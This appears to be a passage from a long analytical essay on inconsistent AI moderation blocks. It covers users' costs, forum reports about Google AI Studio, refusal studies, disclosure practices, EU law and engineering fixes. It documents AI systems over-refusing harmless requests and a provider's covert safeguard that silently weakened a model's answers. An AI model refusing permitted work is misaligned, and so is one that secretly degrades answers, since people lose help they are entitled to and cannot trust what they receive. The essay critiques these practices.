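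Let h be the time the handbook takes, w the time wasted before the nurse turns to it, and p the chance of a block. Going straight to the handbook costs h. Asking the chatbot first costs p(h + w) on average, if an answered question takes almost no time. Asking is therefore a bad bet when

p > h / (h + w).

If a nurse needs five minutes to find an answer in the handbook and wastes another ten whenever the service blocks the question, asking the service first saves time on average only if it blocks the question less than a third of the time. At a 30% block rate, the nurse saves an average of only half a minute per question compared with a service that always blocks it, because the nurse would then go straight to the handbook.

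Unpredictable blocks disrupt automated work more, because nobody is there to look up the answer elsewhere. Suppose a nightly job sends 200 harmless requests and a single block stops it. If the service always blocks the same request, the developer finds it in the first test and removes it. But if each request has an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, the job fails on about 18% of nights, usually at a different request. Loukides's news digest and gwinig's legal automations both failed after working normally for long enough that their owners had come to depend on them.

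Unpredictable decisions can also disrupt a whole product. In *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a developer reports that after a change to Gemini, an app for trauma survivors began to refuse requests or give empty stock replies. Therapists and support workers had already started to use the app in their work. This is the developer's own account, but it shows why the timing of a change matters. If the refusals had begun during testing, the developer would have had some extra work to do, but no survivors would have been affected.

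### Answers that vanished in Google AI Studio

Google AI Studio is a website for trying out Google's Gemini models. In March 2026, a user who had written fiction there for more than a year started a forum thread called *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* The user said that the filter used to stop an answer partway and leave the existing text on the screen, but now replaced the whole answer with the notice "Content blocked". Others reported the same change on every model, and one dated it to about March 10–11. By late November the thread had more than 300 replies.

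In a reply that users later attributed to him, Logan Kilpatrick of Google wrote that he hadn't seen the change and asked for a screen recording. He added that AI Studio is "not a creative writing platform" and that the safety behaviour seemed to be "working as intended". In another thread, *Content blocked bug*, someone whom users addressed as a Google representative called the change a "safety check related update" and promised to pass on their feedback. Everything else here about AI Studio comes from user reports, except where another source is named.

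The reports and the second reply are good evidence that blocked answers began to disappear in full, but weaker evidence that the filter became stricter, because users are more likely to notice a missing answer than a shortened one. Users also lose more this way. If the filter triggers at a random point, a writer used to keep half of the answer on average and now keeps none, so the average loss per block doubles even if the number of blocks stays the same.

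Some of the blocked requests sound harmless. One user reported losing a finished answer about a child eating ice cream in a café with his mother. Another used AI Studio to analyse articles and subtitles, and wrote in the AI Studio thread that long outputs often disappeared halfway through.

The report closest to the nurse's experience comes from a user who got about a dozen flags on some days and none on others, in the same chat with the same core prompts. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this. If the user averaged six flags a day and each came independently, a day with none would occur about once in 400 days, and a day with 12 or more about once in 50. Something else probably varied too, such as the filter, the amount of use or the conversation itself, which gets longer with every message.

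### Paying for another try

Users reported that blocked answers counted against their daily quota. One used five requests on a single text without getting an answer. If each try is blocked independently with probability p, an answer takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, so at p = 50% a quota of 20 requests yields about ten answers. One user compared this to gambling with a paid quota, because the block notice gave no reason that could help with the next attempt.

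In June 2026, Google said that failed AI requests would no longer count against users' quotas (Shrivastava, 2026, *Google fixes Gemini Omni bug, stops charging users for failed requests*). This may not cover safety blocks, because the model may have already generated the answer when the filter removes it.

Whether another try is worth making depends on how often the service blocks that question, which users can't see. Suppose the service always blocks half of the nurse's risky questions and blocks the other half 30% of the time. After one block, a second try has a 16% chance of success. After two blocks, a third try has only a 6% chance, because the question is very probably one that the service always blocks.

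Experience with one service may not help with another. Anthropic tells developers that re-sending a stopped request usually leads to another stop, but the AI Studio user with the dozen flags found that blocks almost always cleared by the second or third attempt. The same user estimated that at least 70% of the blocks were false positives. Such estimates depend on what people count as a false positive. A user in *Content blocked bug* counted a block as false if the same message went through on a later try. This test detects inconsistent decisions but misses harmless requests that the service blocks every time.

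### Looking for a fault, and staying away

People who can't see why they were blocked tend to look for the cause in what they wrote. AI Studio users blamed strong emotions, medical scenes, repeated prompts or the language they wrote in. Several Russian speakers and a Persian speaker suspected that the filter was stricter in their languages, which is plausible, but nobody published a count of attempts to support it.

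Random variation can easily mislead users about why a text was blocked. If the service blocks a text half the time, even a wording change that has no effect will seem to fix it half the time. A user would have to send each version about 36 times to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new wording cuts the block rate from 50% to 20%. With a quota of 20 requests a day, the test would take four days.

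The tone of refusals may encourage users to keep searching for better wording. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models tend to express disapproval of the request or give advice on proper behaviour when they refuse, whereas people usually soften a refusal. On average, only 3% of the models' refusals began with an explanation. A nurse who gets a disapproving reply on Tuesday could reasonably conclude that the question was badly worded, even if the same question was answered on Monday.

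Unpredictable decisions also give users a reason to stay further from the limit. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.50 and scores that vary by a standard deviation of 0.05, a user who accepts at most a 2% risk of a block has to stick to questions whose scores average 0.40 or less. Without the variation, everything up to 0.50 would be safe. Users can't see their scores, so they avoid whole subjects. A fiction author in the AI Studio thread reported having to "adapt everything". The provider may not notice this effect, because the measured block rate falls when people stop asking questions that might be blocked.

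Other users cut back or left. One reported going from three or four hours a day in AI Studio to about one because they were tired of regenerating answers. Another had moved to Claude Opus 4.6, but also complained about the input field and the removal of an older Gemini model, so the filter was only part of the reason. A third decided not to continue after an API trial, partly because finding out why harmless text was blocked used up the quota. We can't tell from the thread how common this was, since people who weren't bothered had little reason to post.

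### Experiments with refusals

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data on how people react to refusals. In February 2026, 599 people in the United States each read 18 questions with an AI system's replies and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals. In some groups, the refusals said only that the AI was unable to answer. In others, they also gave a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information. Half of the remaining replies were correct and half were deliberately wrong.

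| | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals in 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal clearly helped when refusals were rare. The gain was smaller with four refusals and could be due to chance. Even with a reason, people liked refusals less than wrong answers, although they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate than correct ones.

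The refusals didn't noticeably affect how people judged the other replies. Average satisfaction was 3.38 in the group without refusals and 3.21 in the group with two explained refusals. Sixteen replies at 3.38 and two refusals at 1.91 average 3.22, so the refusals' own low scores account for nearly all of the drop. People also didn't treat refusals as a sign of care, since they rated answers from a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than answers from one that never did.

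Participants who strongly disliked uncertainty gave the refusing systems lower overall ratings. Unpredictable decisions may also bother these people most, but the experiment didn't test that. The refusals were about missing knowledge, not safety. The participants also hadn't chosen the questions and didn't need the answers, so a nurse with a patient waiting would presumably mind a refusal more than they did.

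Nahar and colleagues also summarise earlier studies. Wester and colleagues found brief refusals without a justification especially frustrating. Zheng and colleagues found that explanations made refusals more acceptable, though people still preferred an answer. Pasch found that users rated refusals on ethical grounds lower than ordinary replies. These studies compared different kinds of refusal, or refusals with answers, so they don't isolate what happens to trust when a service answers a question one day and refuses it the next. The new experiment doesn't isolate this either, because no participant saw the same question twice.

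### An experiment on day-to-day inconsistency

A study that isolates this effect would need to keep the number of blocks constant and vary only their predictability. Participants could use an assistant for ten working days on paid tasks in which the same harmless questions keep coming back. The researchers would assign them at random to three versions:

- One version never blocks anything.
- One always blocks the same 10% of questions.
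- One blocks a new random 10% of questions each day.

Comparing the first two versions shows how much predictable false positives harm users, and comparing the last two shows how much harm unpredictability adds. Each daily decision should hold until the next morning. Otherwise, participants with the third version could get more answers by trying again, and the groups would no longer face the same number of blocks. Different participants should also have different questions blocked, so that one unusually important question can't decide the result.

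The researchers should also record repeated tries, time spent rewording and questions that participants stop asking, because ratings alone would miss much of the burden on users. At the end, they could offer each participant a choice between another week with the assistant and a sum of money. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 390 people per group. That difference is about 0.2 points out of 5 on the overall rating scale that Nahar and colleagues used. Adding reasons to half of the blocks would show whether an explanation makes up for inconsistency, but it would take more participants.

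### Whether an arbitrary decision is a wrong in itself

Some researchers think a random decision wrongs people even if it does them little harm. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a classifier for toxic posts 40 times, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a leading public model. For 34% of the test statements, at least two of the 35 versions gave different answers. They compare this to a court in which the judge sometimes flips a coin.

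One argument against unpredictable moderation rests on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information". Restrictions on that freedom have to follow rules laid down in law, and a decision that depends on a random seed doesn't. On this view, the procedure is unjust even when the decision happens to be correct. The person affected also can't discover the problem, because the disagreement shows up only when someone compares several versions of the model.

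The 34% figure overstates the problem for most users. It counts a statement if even one version dissents, so it tends to rise with the number of versions. Two versions picked at random disagreed on only 8.3% of statements, and the researchers had chosen test sets that were hard for classifiers. On contested statements, the versions split about 86% to 14% on average. The legal argument is also limited because human rights treaties primarily bind states, not companies, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge.

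Their coin flip also differs from the nurse's experience because the randomness comes in during training. An arbitrary decision can still be predictable, since the finished classifier can give the same one every day until the company retrains it.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) discuss employers and lenders and reject the idea that isolated arbitrary decisions wrong people. They argue that people have an interest in being able to plan, but no general right to predictable decisions. If "arbitrary" instead means that a lender uses a poor method for picking good borrowers, the complaint assumes that the lender has a duty to serve its own interests well, and they say there is no such duty. The demand to treat like cases alike fails for a similar reason, because a method that treats two equally good borrowers differently is just less effective.

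Creel and Hellman allow an exception for promises. An employer who announces the criteria for a job may owe it to applicants to use them, although Creel and Hellman doubt that relying on an announcement is usually enough. AI Studio may be an example. It shows controls for the strictness of its safety filters, but users complained that turning them off made no difference. A user in the thread quoted Kilpatrick as saying that these were "a very old set of safety filters" that mostly no longer applied. If so, someone who relied on the controls has a stronger complaint than someone who had bad luck with a filter.

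Creel and Hellman do object to systematic exclusion. If many employers use the same screening software, or different software trained on the same data, one mistake can shut a person out of a whole job market. If every chatbot made the same mistakes, the chemists whose harmless questions the 2025 filters often blocked would face a milder form of this exclusion. Being refused an answer matters less than being refused a job, but the harm grows as professionals come to depend on these tools.

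They propose adding randomness to the decisions. Suppose two equally accurate hiring programs each overlook one qualified applicant, Alice in one case and Juan in the other. An employer that always uses the first program never considers Alice. If it picks a program at random for each decision, both applicants have a chance of being considered, and accuracy stays the same.

### A blocked specialist and a blocked public

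A simple example tests both arguments. A service has 1,000 users who each ask ten harmless questions a day, and it wrongly blocks about 100 of the 10,000 questions. In the first version, all the blocks fall on ten toxicologists, who never get an answer and have learned to go straight to a handbook, which takes five minutes. In the second, every question has a 1% chance of being blocked, and users who are blocked waste ten minutes before they turn to a handbook.

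| | Ten toxicologists always blocked | Everyone blocked at random |
|---|---|---|
| People affected each day | 10 | about 96 |
| Total time lost each day | 500 minutes | 1,500 minutes |
| Time lost per affected person in 250 working days | 208 hours | 6 hours |

Random blocks waste three times as much time in total as consistent ones, but consistent blocks put a far heavier burden on each person affected. Creel and Hellman's concern about exclusion is a reason to prefer random blocks. If a blocked user can get the answer with a second try that takes one minute, random blocks waste only about 100 minutes in total and are better on both measures. For unattended jobs that stop at the first block, consistent blocks may be better because the developer can plan around them.

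Noise in moderation decisions mostly affects borderline requests, so it doesn't spread blocks evenly across users. Toxicologists, who often send such requests, would still get most of the blocks. Realistically, a toxicologist who would otherwise be blocked every time would be blocked half the time, which reduces the exclusion without spreading it to the public.

Companies can spread errors across users without letting decisions change from day to day. Each company could randomly assign every user one of several equally good classifiers and keep that assignment. A toxicologist blocked by one company would then have a fair chance with another, and would know what to expect from both. Gomez and colleagues would still object that chance had decided who got the answer.

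Occasional wrong blocks are better for a user than constant ones if the user knows how often they happen. A toxicologist who knows the odds can skip the chatbot and open the handbook, so she is no worse off because the chatbot would have answered on some days. If she doesn't know the odds, she may try the chatbot first and waste ten minutes whenever it blocks her, then spend another five with the handbook. A service that blocks half of her questions and answers the rest almost at once would then take her 7.5 minutes per question on average, while one that blocks them all would take five, because she would go straight to the handbook.

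## What providers disclose and what they could disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft usually tell users when a filter has stopped something, but they publish much less about changes to the filters.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | Notice of a fallback and the name of the model that answered | Notice of an extra check, after which the answer may not appear | "Content blocked" in AI Studio | Error message in Azure |
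| Reason given | One of five categories, or none | A safety message | Scores by category from the configurable filter, but no reason in AI Studio's notice | Category of harm |
| Filter changes | Some announced with a date | Some mentioned in release notes | AI Studio's March 2026 change discussed on a forum after complaints | No public changelog as of August 2025 |
| Does the filter stay the same for a given model version? | No | Not promised; the separate moderation model gets continuous upgrades | Yes, for the configurable filter | Not promised |

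### Reason codes

When a classifier stops a request, Anthropic's API returns a category: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, or other areas of the usage policy. The digoxin question would presumably be categorized as "bio". The API also returns a one-sentence explanation, but the wording can change, so software should rely on the category. Some refusals have no category.

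The category also determines whether the customer pays for a request blocked before any output. Anthropic doesn't charge for these requests in the cybersecurity category, but it does in the biology, AI-development and reasoning categories. It charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and says it chose the categories with "low volumes of false positives". Its help page for app users instead says these categories have the lowest false positive rates.

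The number of false positives in a field is different from the false positive rate. Suppose a filter stops 400 of 10,000 harmless biology questions a day and 4,000 of a million harmless requests from programmers. Biology then has a tenth as many false positives but ten times the rate. A hospital whose harmless questions are blocked would want to know the rate.

### The missing changelog for Azure's filter

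In *Updates to content filtering?*, a post on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Donoher (2025) asked for a timeline of changes to Azure's filter. Donoher's software used GPT-4 to turn incident reports into structured data. In July 2025, one prompt triggered the self-harm filter about 60% of the time, perhaps because the report described injuries. A few weeks later, with the same model and filter settings, the same prompt consistently passed the filter.

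Chance is an unlikely explanation. At a 60% block rate, five tries in a row would get through only about 1% of the time, and ten in a row about 0.01%. The post doesn't give the number of tries, but a change in the filter fits the description well. Donoher benefited from the change but still wanted to know about it, because another "stealth" change might bring the problem back.

A volunteer moderator said that there was no public changelog, that Microsoft didn't always announce updates individually, and that it could adjust the classifiers without changing the interface version. This was not an official statement, and Microsoft may have begun to publish more since August 2025.

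A dated entry can be short. In one line on its help page, Anthropic recorded that the biology classifier changed on August 6, 2026 in its own apps and developer platform, the day before the date on the announcement. Anthropic added that four cloud services would follow, but gave no dates for them. A hospital that uses Claude through one of those services therefore couldn't match a change in its own logs to the update.

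### Pinning the filter

Developers often pin a model, meaning they request a fixed version so that an update can't unexpectedly change their product. Pinning the model doesn't necessarily pin the filter. Anthropic changed the classifiers on Fable 5 in July and August without changing the model's name. According to the moderator who answered Donoher, Azure customers have been able to choose a filter configuration for each request since February 2025. That fixes the customer's settings, but Microsoft can still change the classifier that applies them. Google comes closest to pinning the filter because it leaves the configurable filter unchanged for a released model version.

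Anthropic lets developers choose which model handles a request after a filter flags it. By default, a developer who turns on automatic fallbacks gets whichever model Anthropic recommends for that category of request, and the recommendation can change. The developer can instead name up to three models from a permitted list. A hospital that has tested Opus 4.8 on drug questions could therefore choose it as the fallback, but the hospital couldn't control whether the filter flags a question.

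Unlimited pinning would be unsafe, because customers could keep using a filter with a known weakness, such as Fable 5's June cybersecurity filter. A provider could keep the old filter available for, say, 30 days after a routine update and apply urgent fixes to everyone at once. During that time, the hospital could send its 500 most common questions through both versions and see which ones the new filter blocks.

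### Appeals

Formal appeals mostly concern accounts. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists account restrictions, warnings and limits on sharing among the actions OpenAI may take and reverse on appeal, but it does not list the blocking of an individual question. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* covers banned accounts, paused organisations and warnings.

Anthropic asks app users to send feedback about a single wrong block. OpenAI offers a thumbs-down button in some places and asks people whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked to send support the time, model, safety message and request ID. Neither company promises on its help page to give a decision on the individual request. Donoher and the AI Studio users complained on public forums.

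The difference also affects which numbers get published. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2026. Successful appeals were about 11% of all appeals and 0.4% of bans. The share of wrong bans could be well above 0.4%, because some wrongly banned users never appeal, and it is probably below 11%, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Single blocks have no appeal process, so there isn't even a rough range for the nurse's problem.

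### The hidden safeguard on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a system card, a 319-page safety document. In it, Anthropic described a safeguard against requests to help develop frontier AI models, for example by building training infrastructure or designing AI chips. According to the original text, which Willison quotes, this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the model less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or adding a small set of retrained parameters.

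Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, where the effect could be large. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would weaken 30% of their answers, or 3% if they sent 1% of the traffic.

Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, mistakenly presented the 0.03% as a share of developers, a figure Anthropic hadn't given. Ready's main objection doesn't depend on the number. Ready, who had trained a ranking system for a small travel app, argued that ordinary companies now use techniques that once belonged to AI labs. A developer at such a company who gets bad advice can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem is unsolvable or a hidden restriction has taken effect. The worry was reasonable, since Anthropic's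 revised system card mentions that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which a developer could easily have blamed on the model or the task.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected other objections:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI labs use safety to justify monopolies.
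- Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic could keep using its best model for AI research while holding others back.
- Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, feared that the restriction would slow research on AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Anthropic ended the secrecy on June 10, one day after the launch. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers would get a reason. The company apologised, writing, "We made the wrong tradeoff." This answered Ready's objection but not Howard's or Neyshabur's, because the restriction remained. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company defended the restriction by pointing to its ban on building competing models and to national security. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’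 AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

Users now get a notice each time the safeguard triggers, but its revised description no longer includes an estimate of how much traffic it affects.

### What secrecy protects

In an explanation that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said hidden safeguards can be narrower, which let the company release Fable 5 quickly "with very few false positives".

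Visible flags can help people get around a filter, because they learn from every attempt. A provider can compensate by flagging more of the harmless requests near the line. Suppose a hidden filter wrongly affects 100 people a day, and a visible one that is equally hard to get around wrongly affects 2,000. The hidden filter does less total harm unless each person it affects loses more than 20 times as much as each person affected by the visible one. If a visible fallback wastes ten minutes of a person's time, the break-even point is 200 minutes. A developer who spends a day looking for a bug that doesn't exist because of a hidden filter loses more than that.

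Hidden filters are also harder to correct, because users can't report a false positive they can't see. Anthropic therefore had to base its claim of "very few" on its own tests. By September, the visible version was in one of the three categories with few false positives, so making the filter visible apparently didn't require a margin wide enough to cause many wrong flags. But this is weak evidence, because the category covers a narrow subject, where even a small number of false positives could be a high rate.

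The argument for secrecy applies only to measures that a provider can hide. Users notice a block because they get no answer. Fallbacks, rerouting and weakened answers can go unnoticed, so a notice gives an attacker new information, but these are also the cases where a notice matters most to harmless users. A reason code adds little for an attacker, who already knows what the request was about. Exact scores, the threshold and the provider's test questions would help an attacker far more, so a provider has good reason to keep them private.

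Whether providers should explain what causes false positives is harder to decide. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warned developers that git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program, could trigger a filter meant to catch help with weapons of mass destruction. Programmers would have been unlikely to guess this. The warning also revealed something about the filter, but Anthropic evidently thought it was worth publishing.

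The case for secrecy is weakest for information about the filter as a whole. A block rate on 2,000 harmless questions doesn't reveal how the filter will treat any particular request. A dated notice appears after the change, and people who test the filter regularly would notice the change anyway. News that a filter has become more lenient might encourage new attempts to get past it, but Anthropic published such news in August, with a percentage. After an urgent fix, a provider could delay the notice until every product has the new filter.

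### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act covers changes to terms, error rates and reasons for decisions. Lawmakers designed it mainly for services that carry or store what users post, so it fits chatbots awkwardly.

Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires providers to describe their moderation tools in their terms, including algorithmic decision-making, and to tell users about significant changes to those terms. If the terms merely mention automated classifiers, a company can retrain a classifier every week without changing the terms, so users would get no notice.

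Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (Prighter's copy) requires transparency reports to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out that the term "accuracy" is vague and that literal accuracy is unsuitable when one kind of content is much rarer than the other. For example, the filter in the earlier service, which received 10 million harmless and 1,000 harmful requests a day, made 5,050 mistakes and was 99.95% accurate. A filter that never flags anything would make only 1,000 mistakes and be 99.99% accurate.

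OpenAI's DSA report for 2024 shows how little a provider can disclose under this heading. OpenAI says that a new version of its moderation model improved by 42% on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. If that is a relative gain, the score could have risen from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.60 to 0.85, for example, but neither score shows what share of harmless requests the model flags. The passage is also about moderating GPTs (custom versions of ChatGPT that users build and share), not about blocking questions in ordinary chats.

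Article 17 of the Digital Services Act contains the duty that would help the nurse most. It requires "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when a service removes or restricts content, as quoted in ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), a think-tank report. The article applies to hosting services, which store information at their users' request. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's search function qualifies as hosting because it stores users' feedback.

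Even if that is right, Article 17 concerns information that the user provided and that the service considers illegal or against its terms. When an output filter blocks an answer about digoxin, the blocked text comes from the model, not the user. A provider whose filter has a safety margin also isn't accusing the nurse of breaking a rule, and OpenAI tells users that a notice of an extra check doesn't by itself mean the company has found a violation. It is therefore doubtful that users have a right to a statement of reasons for one blocked answer, though a user with a suspended account has a stronger claim.

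OpenAI and Anthropic describe the reach of the EU Digital Services Act differently. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the ChatGPT chat interface among the services it covers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai are in scope, and that the model's built-in protections also apply to the rest.

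On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings stricter duties from January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that these duties will cover the search function, but that how far they apply to ordinary chat is still unsettled. OpenAI will have to assess risks, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks. If researchers can show that mistaken blocks threaten access to information, they might obtain block rates that no outside test can measure. Access to these rates could be more valuable to users than the rules on changed terms.

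### The AI Act and US state law

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires chatbot providers to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. It also requires makers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. A hospital that builds a chatbot on such a model might argue that this documentation should cover a filter that often blocks drug questions. But the Act doesn't require providers to explain individual blocks to users or to announce each new classifier.

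California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It addresses catastrophic risks, so it does not cover a wrongly blocked question about digoxin. Other state laws cover particular uses, such as companion chatbots, and are unlikely to create a general duty to announce filter changes.

### A model change notice

Providers could publish useful notices without waiting for a law. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 already includes one useful figure. The model hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public set of programming tasks. Programmers can learn more from this figure than from the launch average of under 5% of sessions, because the tasks are known and someone can rerun them after an update.

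A notice for the nurse's filter might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | Tuesday, October 13, 2026 |
| Category | Biology and medicine |
| Products | Apps and developer interface on October 13; partner clouds on October 20 |
| Direction | More lenient overall |
| Test | 2,000 harmless questions, many of them borderline, each sent once before and once after |
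| Questions blocked | 240 before, 140 after |
| Newly answered | 130 |
| Newly blocked | 30 |
| Net change | 100 fewer blocks |
| Gross change | 160 changed decisions |
| Noise | 24 changed decisions when the old filter ran twice |
| Appeal | "Report a wrong block" button or request number; a person replies within five working days |

Readers can use the noise entry to interpret the other figures. If about half of the 24 chance flips went from allowed to blocked, roughly 12 of the 30 new blocks may be unrelated to the update.

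If the nurse got an answer on Monday, October 12 and a block the next day, the update might be the cause. The nurse couldn't be sure, since the new filter blocked only 30 (1.7%) of the 1,760 test questions that had got through before, but would have a reason to report the block instead of rewording the question. A nurse who uses the same model through a partner cloud could rule out the update, because the new filter wouldn't arrive there for another week.

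## Engineering steadier decisions

The right remedy for unstable moderation decisions depends on what causes the instability. Averaging several judgments reduces noise but can't undo the effects of retraining, and a careful rollout doesn't help if the classifier is noisy.

### Averaging several judgments

Running models deterministically removes some noise at a modest cost in speed, but only when requests are identical. A provider can also have a noisy judge assess each request several times and follow the majority. If each judgment blocks the request with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of five blocks it with probability

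10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| Chance that one judgment blocks | Chance that a majority of five blocks | Two tries differ, one judgment each | Two tries differ, five judgments each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 16% | 42% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 42% | 27% |

Voting strengthens whatever tendency the judge already has. If a single judgment blocks the nurse's question 70% of the time, voting blocks it more often, which makes the service more predictable but less useful. If a single judgment blocks it 50% of the time, voting doesn't change that rate.

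*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows how to check in advance whether voting will help. The provider takes requests whose correct decisions are known and has the judge assess each one twice. If the judge gets more than twice as many requests wrong exactly once as it gets wrong both times, a majority of three judgments will make fewer mistakes overall than a single judgment.

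Suppose the judge assesses 1,000 harmless questions and blocks 120 of them once and 40 both times. A single judgment then blocks 10% on average, and by Liu's formulas a vote of three blocks between 4.8% and 8.8%. If the judge instead blocks 80 once and 60 both times, a single judgment still blocks 10%, but a vote could block anywhere from 6.4% to 10.8%. (These ranges leave out sampling error.)

On the safety questions in *SafeLawBench* (2025), majority voting raised the average accuracy of 18 out of 20 models. It barely affected some models whose answers hardly varied, and it made one model with low accuracy slightly worse. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Pinterest, a majority vote of three models caught more policy violations than a typical single model, with fewer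 false positives. Pinterest uses these labels to measure how much violating content people see, not to block content.

Voting works only if the judgments are reasonably independent. Five judgments from one model at temperature zero are nearly always the same, so counting them adds little. A low temperature can also make judgments more sensitive to how the instructions are worded. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) lowered the temperature of a Qwen model from 1 to 0. Repeated judgments became almost perfectly consistent, but the variation between differently worded instructions rose nearly fivefold, from a low level. A provider with such a judge may see very little noise until someone edits the instructions, and then see many decisions change at once.

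Combining different kinds of judges helps more than combining similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. They measured this on attempts to get past the filter, so it is unclear how much the combination steadies decisions on harmless requests.

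Five judgments cost five times as much as one, but only borderline requests need them. If the provider collects four extra judgments on 5.5% of traffic, the share that Cunningham and colleagues' probe escalated, the cost of judging rises by 22%. Removing the noise that comes from the model's wording is more expensive because the provider has to generate several answers to the same request. If Tuesday's answer happens to mention the toxic level, all five judgments may correctly flag it, even though most answers to that request wouldn't mention it.

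### A band around the threshold

A provider can set two thresholds instead of one and keep the earlier decision whenever the score falls between them. The table tracks the digoxin question over a week, first with a single threshold of 0.70 and then with thresholds of 0.66 and 0.74.

| Day | Score | Single threshold | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.69 | Answer | Answer |
| Tuesday | 0.71 | Block | Answer |
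| Wednesday | 0.68 | Answer | Answer |
| Thursday | 0.72 | Block | Answer |
| Friday | 0.75 | Block | Block |
| Saturday | 0.71 | Block | Block |
| Sunday | 0.69 | Answer | Block |

The decision changes four times with the single threshold and once with the band. But with the band, the service still blocks the question on Sunday because of Friday's score, even though the question scores the same as it did on Monday. The block lasts until the question scores below 0.66.

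Like voting, the band makes the more common decision even more common. Suppose the daily scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The single threshold would block the question on 31% of days, and the band would block it on 8.5% in the long run, but each block under the band would last about 15 days on average. If the average score were 0.71, the band would raise the share of blocked days from 69% to 91.5%.

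The band also makes decisions less sensitive to small changes in the threshold. Lowering a single threshold from 0.70 to 0.68 would block a question that scores 0.69. If the provider instead lowers both limits of the band by 0.02, to 0.64 and 0.72, the score still lies between them and the service keeps answering.

Some indirect evidence supports this design. *D²-Monitor* (2026) tracked safety scores in language models that write by refining a whole text in steps. Scores close to the boundary often crossed it at the next step, but those more than a small distance away almost never did. If scores vary in a similar way from day to day, a narrow band would prevent most flips.

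The drawback is that a request scoring 0.73 can go through if the service answered it before. A provider that can't accept this can put the whole band below the old threshold, so the service blocks everything above 0.70 and returns to answering only below 0.62. This is at least as safe as the single threshold, but it blocks more harmless requests.

### Remembered decisions

To use a band, the service needs a record of its previous decision. It can store a fingerprint of each request (a short code computed from its content) with the decision and an expiry date. The fingerprint should leave out trivial details such as the date, so that the same question asked on different days still matches. It should include attached files and earlier messages, because they can make otherwise harmless words harmful.

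Storing a moderation decision can make a chance block last. If a classifier blocks a question 20% of the time and the service stores the first result for each user, one in five nurses who ask it never gets an answer. It is better to store the majority result of several judgments and to let blocks expire after a few days so that the service checks them again. If a person finds that a block was wrong, the correction should replace the stored decision.

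Storing fingerprints also creates a record of what people have asked. Customers with zero data retention may not allow this, so they would have to do without the remedy or keep the record on their own servers.

### Training the new classifier to keep correct decisions

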